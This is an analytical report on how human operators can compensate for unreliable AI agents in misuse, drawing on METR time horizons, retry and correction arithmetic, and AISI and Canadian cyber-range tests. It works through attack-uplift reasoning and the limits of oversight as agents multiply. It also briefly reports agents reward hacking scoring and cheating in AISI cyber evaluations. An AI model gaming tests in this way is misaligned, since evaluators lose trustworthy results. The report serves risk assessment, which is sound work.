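# Human operators and unreliable AI agents in misuse

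## What an unreliable agent is and what an operator adds

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. People use agents to write software, analyse data and look for security flaws, and the same abilities could help someone break into a network or build a weapon. Agents often fail, and how much this limits misuse depends partly on the operator, the person who sets the agent's task, reviews its work and decides what happens next. An agent that completes three runs in ten would be a poor substitute for an employee, because somebody would have to check all of its work and redo most of it, but it may still be useful to an operator who can discard the seven failed runs and keep the other three.

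### How an agent works and where it fails

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. The model receives the task and outputs an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result as text. The model then outputs its next action, and the loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or length. Mistakes stay in the text the model uses to produce later actions, so a wrong guess early on can spoil an hour of later work unless the agent catches it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, attributed the progress of recent agents mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from their own mistakes. If so, agents now do some of the repair work that operators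 used to do.

An agent's results can also vary by chance, because a model given the same instruction twice will usually produce different text. Capability and reliability therefore need separate definitions. An agent is capable of a task if it can do it at least sometimes, and its reliability is how often it completes that kind of task correctly over repeated runs. Evaluators usually publish an unaided success rate, which is the share of runs an agent completes with no human help after someone sets the task. Averaging this rate over many tasks mixes capability and reliability.

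METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports how an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was near one half, but another attempt changes the outcome only on the tasks with mixed results. Where the agent always fails, it either lacks the capability or has too little of it for the tests to detect. METR launches six runs per task, and an agent with a one-in-ten chance of success per run would fail all six more than half the time.

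### Time horizons

METR's main measure of unaided performance is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. Neither figure is the time an agent can work alone, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

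For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported both: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, and 27 minutes at 80%. The gap shows how much task length an operator gives up by insisting on moderate reliability. METR's curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness. Two published points fix both parameters, and here b comes to about 0.58. The curve then gives roughly 71% for a one-hour task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 30% for a task of about twenty hours. The agent that completes three runs in ten and the agent that completes four in five can therefore be the same agent on different work. An operator who could cut a long task into half-hour pieces would move the agent up the curve. METR chose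 tasks that nobody can trivially split, however, so the cutting would itself take someone who knows how the work goes.

These numbers are less certain than their precision suggests. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5's 50% horizon a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% horizon is also not an independent measurement, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve. Better results on very long tasks can flatten that curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent has become no worse at short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. If so, a small change in success rate could move an 80% horizon a long way within that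 range, which includes the 27-minute estimate. It is safe to conclude that reliability drops as tasks get longer, but the exact ratio between the two horizons is uncertain.

METR's task set no longer has enough long tasks to measure the most capable agents reliably. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The set had 228 tasks when METR (2026) announced it, and only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Once an agent completes most of the set, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on a handful of tasks or is longer than any of them.

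On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but agents were weaker where success depends on judgement than in coding. An independent check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), supports the trend more than the individual time horizons. It carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation,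 but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained software, machine-learning and security problems that a computer can score. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and in its January note it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR's tasks resemble a cyberattack much more than they resemble laboratory work, so a long software horizon does not show that an agent is reliable in a laboratory.

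Even within computing, AI agents have shorter time horizons on ordinary work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for research tasks inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, compared with the several hours he derived from benchmark trends. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to it, and an insider may be far quicker. He attributes the rest to the messiness of real work. An agent in an unfamiliar network would probably perform worse than its benchmark results suggest, leaving the operator more to fix.

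### Selection, correction and restart

An operator can raise the share of tasks that succeed in three ways. Selection means choosing the correct outputs from several. Correction means finding an error during a run and fixing it, or telling the agent how to fix it. Restart means running a failed task again, from the beginning or from the last correct step.

Selection requires recognising success, which can be far easier than achieving it. A person who could never have written a program can see whether it runs. A laboratory plan cannot be checked this way until somebody carries it out, and a novice may be unable to tell a sound plan from one that is only well written. Verification means checking whether an output is correct, by testing it or by expert judgement, and it limits how well an operator can select.

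Automatic tests are of limited help in identifying successful runs. METR (2025) reviewed agents' software work and concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents perform in practice. In its own evaluations, METR looks for reward hacks, which are runs where an agent satisfies the scoring without doing the task properly, and several human reviewers check the suspicious ones. Even an organisation that wrote the tasks and the scoring therefore needs skilled people to establish which runs succeeded. Where success can only be judged, it also seems doubtful that another AI model could make the selection. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, although the newest models came "borderline above the bar" on that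 task.

To correct an agent, the operator must see that something has gone wrong, find the step where it did, and know what should have happened there. The best figures on this come from experts doing lawful work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's own researchers use coding agents, and stated that agents "still require significant human steering". Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The researchers' help could have had any effect from adding no successes, if all those runs would have succeeded anyway, to more than doubling the number, if all would have failed. OpenAI's count isn't enough to determine where in that range the effect lies, and it may also include interventions in which a researcher only changed the plan. OpenAI also produced the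 figures itself, using an AI classifier to judge success.

Agents needed less of this help as the year went on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, citing OpenAI's November follow-up, reported that the share of tasks completed without intervention rose between March and October from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks and from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks. Rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Work that looked finished could still contain mistakes that took substantial human correction. Fewer interventions also may not mean proportionally less labour. In its January note, METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each repair will take longer.

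Restarting an agent takes patience or money, but hardly any knowledge of the field. Anyone can give the same instruction again or, with enough money, start ten runs at once. As an example of how much computing people will buy when it is available, the median OpenAI researcher used an estimated $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, according to TechRadar, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Those sums cover all their agent use, including restarts, and an attacker might spend far less.

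How much a restart helps depends on the task and on the other two skills. Restarting helps when the agent can do the task but not reliably, and repeats the failure when the agent lacks the capability as well. The operator also needs verification to notice that a run failed, and must know which step was the last correct one to restart from there. Besides wasting computing time, a failed intrusion may alert the defender, and a failed experiment uses up materials.

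Choosing the goal or the target is direction, which is separate from these functions and adds no reliability. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, but those decisions do not change how often an agent completes a given task. Likewise, a person who points an agent at one company's network instead of another's has not fixed any of the agent's errors. Direction can make an agent look more reliable than it is, because an operator who picks only easy targets will see few failures. The distinction matters for attack reports, because the human involved may have rescued failing runs or only supplied a list of victims.

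### Two opposed claims

One view holds that human help makes an agent's unreliability almost irrelevant to misuse. An attacker, unlike an employer, can often ignore the failures and use the successes. Runs cost much less than skilled labour, restarting them takes no training, and in much computer work the result shows whether the attempt worked. Even if each run has only a modest chance of success, the chance of at least one success over many runs can be high, provided the runs are independent enough. On this view, a low unaided success rate gives little reassurance, and evaluators assessing how dangerous an agent is should ask whether it can ever do the task.

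The opposing view is that unreliability still protects against misuse, because few people can repair an agent's work and those who can often do not need the agent. METR wrote in a January note that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors in them have serious consequences and are hard to detect. Some weapons work plausibly belongs in that class, and a novice doing it cannot tell which of the agent's runs succeeded or fix the ones that failed. A network intrusion, which the UK AI Security Institute reproduces on a simulated network, involves a long chain of dependent steps, so an unskilled operator can get stuck at many points.

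The case from need concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it. An expert who can repair every step could often have done the work alone, so the agent adds less. This is the weaker half of the argument, because people who could do a task themselves may still want an agent in order to do more of it, and for cyberattacks volume is a harm in its own right. OpenAI's researchers are experts who nonetheless use agents heavily, and by mid-August they were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own.

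If human help makes an agent's unreliability almost irrelevant, a novice with patience and money should get most of what an expert gets from the same agent. But if unreliability still protects against misuse, the novice should get stuck at the first failure that rerunning the agent doesn't fix.

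## The arithmetic of selecting, correcting and restarting

A simple model shows how much reliability each kind of help can add and where a novice gets stuck. Suppose a task has n = 20 steps, each step depends on the ones before it, and the agent does each step correctly with probability p = 0.9. The task succeeds only if all twenty steps are right, so the unaided success rate is

p^n = 0.9^20 ≈ 12%

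This agent is right nine times in ten at every step and still fails seven tasks in eight.

### Whether errors compound in practice

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute a task would take a person, known in survival analysis as a constant hazard rate. Each agent then has a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon h, and succeeds on a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The agent in the worked example has a half-life of about 6.6 steps, so twenty steps are about three half-lives.

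Ord's half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. The measured gap is wider. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the published figures differ by a factor of almost eleven. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds, so that agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. Ord also warned that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty, so nobody knows how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

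It is also uncertain whether an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average curve flattens even when the risk within each task is constant. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot separate these two explanations, and so analysed repeated runs of the same task, which can separate them under certain assumptions. Zhao found no evidence of a falling risk in these runs. In METR's older data the risk appeared to rise for the five most capable models, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The paper is a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of the derivation, and the data cannot confirm its assumptions. An operator therefore cannot use time horizons to decide whether to check the early or late steps of a task.

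Multiplying the success rates of individual steps works well as a rough description of average results. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks of increasing length, over 10,664 runs, and a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance either crossed a threshold or fell abruptly, with strong models nearly perfect up to a critical length.

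In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles the worked example. They built 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects, and each request started from whatever code the agent had left after the previous one. Ten agents attempted every chain eight times without being told whether their work was right. The agents completed 95% of requests given in isolation. Multiplying that rate over twenty requests predicts that they would complete every request in 36% of chains. In the experiment, every request passed at its own step and nothing broke later in 39% of chains. The final code passed all the tests in a larger share, 51%, because agents sometimes repaired earlier failures.

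### Restarting until a run succeeds

If each run succeeds with probability s, runs are independent and the operator always recognises success, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If s is 12%, the chance of at least one success is about 73% in ten runs and 93% in twenty. The first success takes 1/s runs on average, or about eight. The formula describes the best case for a novice with the patience and money for repeated runs.

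Real agents gain much less from repeated attempts than they would if every task had the same chance of success, because the same agent fails some tasks every time. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt a set of real software issues up to 250 times each. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every attempt on every issue had a 15.9% chance of success, 27 attempts would have solved 99% of them. The extra attempts were still cheap, at under a cent each, or about $1.80 for all 250. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explained the shortfall. On any single problem, the chance of repeated failure shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many problems shrinks much more slowly because a few have very low success rates.

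Later work found the same pattern with fewer attempts. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a coding agent that solved 33% of issues at the first attempt and 50% within five fresh ones. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 87% within five. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed 71% of chains in at least one of eight attempts, compared with more than 98% expected under independence. In their re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, although a model with independent runs predicted about 60%. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports on an agent that ran eight times on each of 150 tasks and succeeded in 68% of its runs. If every task had carried a 68% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded all eight times on about seven tasks and failed all eight times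 on none. It actually succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28.

A failed run is therefore a bad sign for the next one. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, separated three causes of failure and noted that a retry helps only with a bad run. They gave the example of an imaginary agent that succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If half the tasks are hard, its first attempt at a random task has a 50% chance of success. After one failure the task is probably a hard one, and the chance for a second attempt drops to 18%. In a pilot with two older Llama models, task difficulty explained 53% of the variation in outcomes and chance differences between runs explained 42%, so real agents have plenty of bad runs that a retry could fix. But these are difficult to identify, and the automatic predictors that Shi and Assunção tested mostly recognised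 hard tasks and weak models.

A novice might also hand the failed task to a different model. On the best-known benchmark of software issues, Shi and Assunção calculated that passing every failure to one fixed second model would raise the success rate by about 7 percentage points, even with perfect detection of failures. They attributed the gain to the extra attempt, because choosing a model to suit each issue added almost nothing. Issues that none of the seven models solved accounted for 45% of all failures.

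Restarts are still valuable, but how much they help varies between agents that perform similarly on a single attempt. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, GPT-6 Astra completed 53% of chains per attempt and the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51%. Within eight attempts, Astra completed 64% and GLM-5.3-Flash 78%. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% per attempt. Someone with a perfect test of success could therefore have finished more chains by running the freely downloadable GLM-5.3-Flash up to eight times than by running Opus 5.5 once.

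Evaluators can capture this difference with two numbers. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent completes in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share it completes in all of them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks and found that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Inconsistency is a defect in unattended work, where pass^k is the relevant measure, but it also makes restarting worthwhile. The paper's consistency score averages (2x − 1)^2 over tasks, where x is the success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails gets the maximum score. A higher score can therefore mean either that an agent needs less help or that restarting it won't help.

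### Correcting step by step

Now let the operator watch the twenty steps. The operator catches a wrong step with probability d and has the agent redo it, as often as necessary. Each attempt at a step is right, wrong and missed, or wrong and caught, and only a caught error leads to another attempt. The chance that a step ends correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

This assumes that a redo is as likely to be right as a first attempt, whatever went wrong before, and that the operator never rejects a correct step. The table's middle column gives the resulting success rate for the whole task. The right-hand column replaces the first assumption with a harsher one, that the agent gets only one redo, which works a quarter of the time.

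| Share of wrong steps the operator catches (d) | Task success if a redo is as good as a first attempt | Task success with one redo that works a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 21% |

On the optimistic assumption, correcting steps takes much less computing than restarting. At d = 0.9, the agent with correction makes about 22 attempts at steps to reach an 80% chance of success. Restarting whole runs takes about 165 steps, on average, to get one success. But the operator who restarts checks eight finished results, while the one who corrects has to judge 22 intermediate steps, most of which show no obvious sign of being right or wrong. Anyone may be able to see that a program has crashed, but it takes training to see that a step that ran without an error message produced the wrong result.

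Suspicion is no substitute for that training. If the operator also rejects correct steps with probability r, the chance that a step ends correct becomes

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

An operator who guesses, with d and r both at 0.5, leaves the figure at 0.9 and the whole task at 12%. AI reviewers did about as well as guessing in Cuadron and Gupta's test, where models were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished piece of code was correct. On that evidence, a novice who delegates the checking to another agent would add almost nothing.

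People do better, though not reliably. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, two human annotators examined 30 failed runs and 10 successful ones included as decoys. One annotator found no mistake in 11 of the failed runs and the other in 7, giving a d of 63% and 77% for whole runs. Between them they wrongly flagged one decoy. They agreed on the exact step where the run went wrong in 15 of the 30 failed runs. The sample is small and the cases were hard, but a person has to locate that step to restart from the last correct one. In a controlled study described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault.

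Correction requires fixing the error as well as finding it, as the right-hand column shows. Cuadron and Gupta tested how well agents fix errors by telling them, after every failed request, that verification had failed, and allowing one repair. This message corresponds to d = 1 with no false alarms. It doesn't give the cause or the remedy, so it is roughly what a novice with a perfect test could contribute. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures, and completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. When the message named the failing test, they fixed between a quarter and a half. Repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke. Seven extra attempts at the whole chain, with success recognised perfectly, had added 20 points, so for these agents restarting without a diagnosis worked better than correcting without one. An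 expert who knows the remedy can do more than either by dictating the step or doing it personally, but is then supplying capability as well as reliability.

The agent's own history makes repairs harder. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their earlier errors are still in the text they work from, and that asking them to check themselves does not fully fix this. On a task where older steps did not matter, showing the model only its most recent steps helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect of earlier errors disappears when models reason at length before each answer, so it may matter less for current agents. But a fresh conversation does not remove the mistake from the work. Cuadron and Gupta began every request with a clean conversation, and requests that started from broken code still failed about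 twice as often.

### Selecting when good outputs are rare

So far the operator who restarts has recognised every success. Suppose instead that an agent produces many candidate outputs, of which a share s are good, and that the operator accepts a share t of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones. The precision of the selection, meaning the share of accepted outputs that are good, is

st / (st + (1 − s)f)

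With s = 2% and t = 90%, precision is about 16% if the operator wrongly accepts one bad output in ten, and about 65% if the operator wrongly accepts one in a hundred. Accepting slightly more of the good outputs would hardly change either figure. When good outputs are rare, precision depends mostly on how reliably the operator rejects bad ones.

The number of outputs does not appear in the formula, so generating more of them cannot improve precision. Brown and colleagues saw this on mathematics problems without an automatic checker. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but it raised the success rate of the standard automatic methods for picking an answer only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that wrong solutions that pass an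 automatic check persist however many samples a model draws.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, worked out how this affects the value of further attempts. They let models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set but failed the second. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a strong one. When accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten even with free computing, because the tasks that take many attempts are the hard ones, where a pass is most likely to be false. For a weak model and a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The models are old, but the limit comes from the test and applies to any agent that can produce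 wrong work that passes.

An unskilled operator can partly overcome this with a second test. If each test passes 10% of bad outputs and 90% of good ones, and the two fail independently, adding the second raises precision in the example from 16% to 62%, nearly as much as the much stricter single test does. Independence is again hard to achieve, since running the same test twice adds nothing and two generic tests tend to miss the same subtle fault.

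How much a false acceptance sets the operator back depends on how they can test the output. At f = 10% the operator accepts more than six outputs for each good one, and has to try them to learn which it is. Trying them may take minutes if they are programs, but in laboratory work each trial can take days. If no trial is possible, the operator can't tell which of the plausible outputs is good.

### Attempts that cannot be repeated

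An operator can restart the task or redo a step only if the failure left things as they were. If m of the twenty steps allow only one attempt, the chance of success cannot exceed p^m, or 59% for five such steps, even if the operator catches every error afterwards. An expert can beat this limit by reading the agent's proposed actions and rejecting bad ones before they take effect, but a novice who judges by results cannot.

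Failures can also end the whole effort by alerting a defender. Let s now be the success rate per run and q the chance that a failed run leads to discovery. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success before discovery is

s / (s + (1 − s)q)

At the worked example's 12% success rate per run, an operator who keeps restarting has about a 73% chance of succeeding before being discovered if the defender notices one failed run in twenty. That chance falls to 22% if the defender notices half of the failed runs, and to 12% if every failure leads to discovery. Good detection therefore removes most of the benefit of restarting. An operator who corrects steps and raises each run's success rate to 80% would still succeed 89% of the time against the defender who notices half of the failures, provided that the corrected errors had not alerted the defender.

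The formula covers only one target. An attacker with a long list of targets can move on after each discovery, and may lose almost nothing from a failed run unless defenders warn each other. Detection therefore protects a particular organisation from a persistent but unskilled attacker much better than it protects everybody from an indiscriminate one. The formula also treats runs as independent, but if the agent cannot get into a given network, further runs only add chances of discovery.

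### How many agents one person can supervise

Computing is for sale, but the operator's attention is limited. If each hour of an agent's work needs a minutes of review, one person can supervise at most

60 / a

agents at a time. Five minutes of review per hour allows twelve agents and twenty minutes allows three. Those are upper limits, since runs do not finish in a convenient order and people take breaks. A low figure for a is plausible in some attacks, given that Anthropic described minutes of human review for hours of agent work in an espionage campaign it reported in 2025.

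The limit changes the comparison between restarting and correcting. Suppose a run of the twenty-step task takes an agent an hour. An operator who only checks final results, at five minutes each, can run twelve agents and gets about 1.5 successes an hour at the unaided rate of 12%. An expert who spends twenty minutes reviewing each agent-hour and catches 90% of errors can run only three agents but gets about 2.2 successes an hour, assuming redone steps are as good as first attempts. Correcting produces more successes than restarting as long as it takes less than about six times as much review per agent-hour. Where a script can check the results, a falls towards zero, and money becomes the limit for an operator who restarts.

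Two agents with almost the same unaided success rate can need quite different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. A plausible reason is that the second system's failures were easier to predict, so reviewers could skip more of its good work.

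Supervising more agents also lowers d. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term oversight saturation for the point at which agents work faster than people can review. Reviewers then come to trust the output too much, or tire of repeated approval requests and grant them by reflex. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that users often can't keep up with the demands of overseeing agents in real time. Neither paper gives a number of agents at which this happens. In the model, if the expert with three agents takes on six, halves the review time and catches 50% of errors instead of 90%, output falls from about 2.2 successes an hour to 1.9.

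## Controlled tests of guided and unguided agents in cyber tasks

In cybersecurity, measured success rates can replace assumed ones because software can usually check whether an attack on a test network worked. Most of these measurements cover agents working alone. Only a few experiments pair a person with an agent, and even fewer compare people with different skill levels.

### How far agents get alone

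The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

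Someone who can rerun these agents has a much higher chance of success than the single-run rates. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of at least one success in three runs, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has a 94% chance. Restarts should work well here because the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same network. They can also be cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* puts the cost of a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85, so ten runs would cost about $850.

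For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 runs of a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 each, but this may not work. If the model lacks the skill for one of the later steps, all 70 runs will stop before it. Even Opus 4.6 completed only 16 steps on average and never took over the network in ten runs. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, at $46 a run, reached about the level of Opus 4.5. The most capable models were well beyond that by the summer, when GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation, according to The Decoder.

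With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so results on this range alone can't show that the newer Mythos Preview is better than the older one or than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a similar argument from sceptics, who noted that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on various tests of hacking skill. The newer Mythos Preview completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control technology, in 3 of 10 runs. The early version never completed it, which does point to an improvement between the versions.

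On single tasks Mythos Preview was far more reliable. AISI has six self-contained security tasks that it estimates would each take an expert more than eight hours, and the model completed all six every time on a fraction of the budget. Length alone therefore does not make a task hard for it. The range is harder because it chains dozens of steps across many machines. The early version averaged 22 of the range's 32 steps over ten runs. Three runs completed all 32, so the seven that failed averaged about 18. An operator who could get such a run moving again would start more than halfway through the attack.

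The range is easier to attack than many real networks, and failed attempts are easier to retry. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alert. The agent also starts inside the network, so the success rates don't cover breaking in. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems. If a defender noticed half of all failed runs, an attacker whose agent succeeds 30% of the time would have a 46% chance of succeeding before being discovered.

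AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges, but as of late October its list of published work included no result from a defended range. AISI staff used frontier models for two weeks to search a staging version of AISI's own research platform, a defended cloud environment, and found a previously undiscovered fault that let malicious users impersonate others. But they were examining a system they run themselves, with colleagues available to confirm each finding. Automatic scoring is another weakness, as it is in METR's tests. In July AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

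### What an expert's plan adds

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested one kind of human help, a plan that an expert writes before the run. Canada's National Research Council did the work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Earlier benchmarks such as Cybench (2024) had also split security challenges into subtasks, mainly to measure partial progress, but they used puzzles on a single machine. *Autonomous Adversary* used a Windows network of several machines, in which the agent controlled one computer and had to reach a protected file on another.

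The agents ran in three modes. In the fully autonomous mode, the agent received only the goal and some facts about its starting point. In the self-planned mode, it first wrote its own list of tasks and decided how to tell whether each had succeeded. In the expert-planned mode, a person supplied the ordered list and the check for each task. Nobody intervened during any run. A second copy of the same AI model judged whether each task was complete, and the agent could retry a failed task. The table shows how many of the listed tasks were completed. The second scenario requires more moves between machines and accounts than the first.

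| Model | Scenario | Fully autonomous | Self-planned | Expert-planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | First | 16/20 | 10/20 | 9/9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | First | 5/20 | 19/20 | 9/9 |
| GPT-5.1 | First | 2/10 | 6/13 | 9/9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | First | 4/11 | 5/9 | 3/9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | First | no result | 2/10 | 1/9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Second | 10/20 | 4/20 | 6/10 |
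| Claude Opus 4.5 | Second | 7/20 | 8/20 | 6/10 |
| GPT-5.1 | Second | 3/16 | 2/15 | 5/10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Second | 3/11 | 2/11 | 4/10 |

With an expert's plan, three of the five models completed the whole first scenario. They also worked much faster. Sonnet 4.5 took 17 minutes with the plan and more than three hours without one.

Mamun and colleagues picked the best of several runs for each entry and did not report how many runs they made, so these figures already include selection by a person and are not success rates per run. The fractions are also hard to compare across modes, because the agents wrote their own task lists in two of them. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks in the first scenario, but access to the final target was among the four it failed, so an attacker would have got nothing from that run. Opus 4.5 failed one of the 20 tasks it had set itself, but worked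 around the failure and read the protected file.

Besides having skill, whoever wrote the plan knew the test network and knew that the route led to the file. An expert attacking an unfamiliar company would have to discover the route first, so an expert's plan would probably bring a smaller gain against a real target than the one in the table.

Mamun and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is often executing and verifying dependent steps, more than forming a plan. The second scenario supports this, since no model completed more than six tasks in ten even with the plan. The first scenario supports it much less, because the plan took GPT-5.1 from two tasks in ten to the whole chain. For that model, a lack of planning, or of the knowledge inside the plan, was a large part of the problem. The expert also supplied the checks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of help with planning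 from that of help with verification. A proper test of the claim would need the opposite case, in which the agent plans and a person carries out or checks the steps.

The logs support the claim better than the scores do. Failures clustered around keeping the agent's tools running on the intended machine, moving from one account to a more powerful one, and telling partial success from full success. Even successful tasks often took several attempts; one early set-up task needed four and another task needed nine. In Sonnet's long autonomous run, the agent tried 15 times to obtain an administrator's credentials, using about 260,000 tokens, and never succeeded. An operator would have to recognise a loop like that and know another way in.

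Some errors would have been easier for a person to catch. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 continued as though it had administrator access after the judge had marked the relevant tasks as failed. It tried an old password on a new machine, which didn't work, and the run ended short of its goal. A novice who read the judge's verdict could have stopped the agent at that point, but would still have needed the missing credentials.

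Mamun and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand only for the expert-planned runs, and they say the judge is prone to both false rejections and false acceptances. Some of DeepSeek's failures came from errors at the company hosting the model. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may need an expert's plan less.

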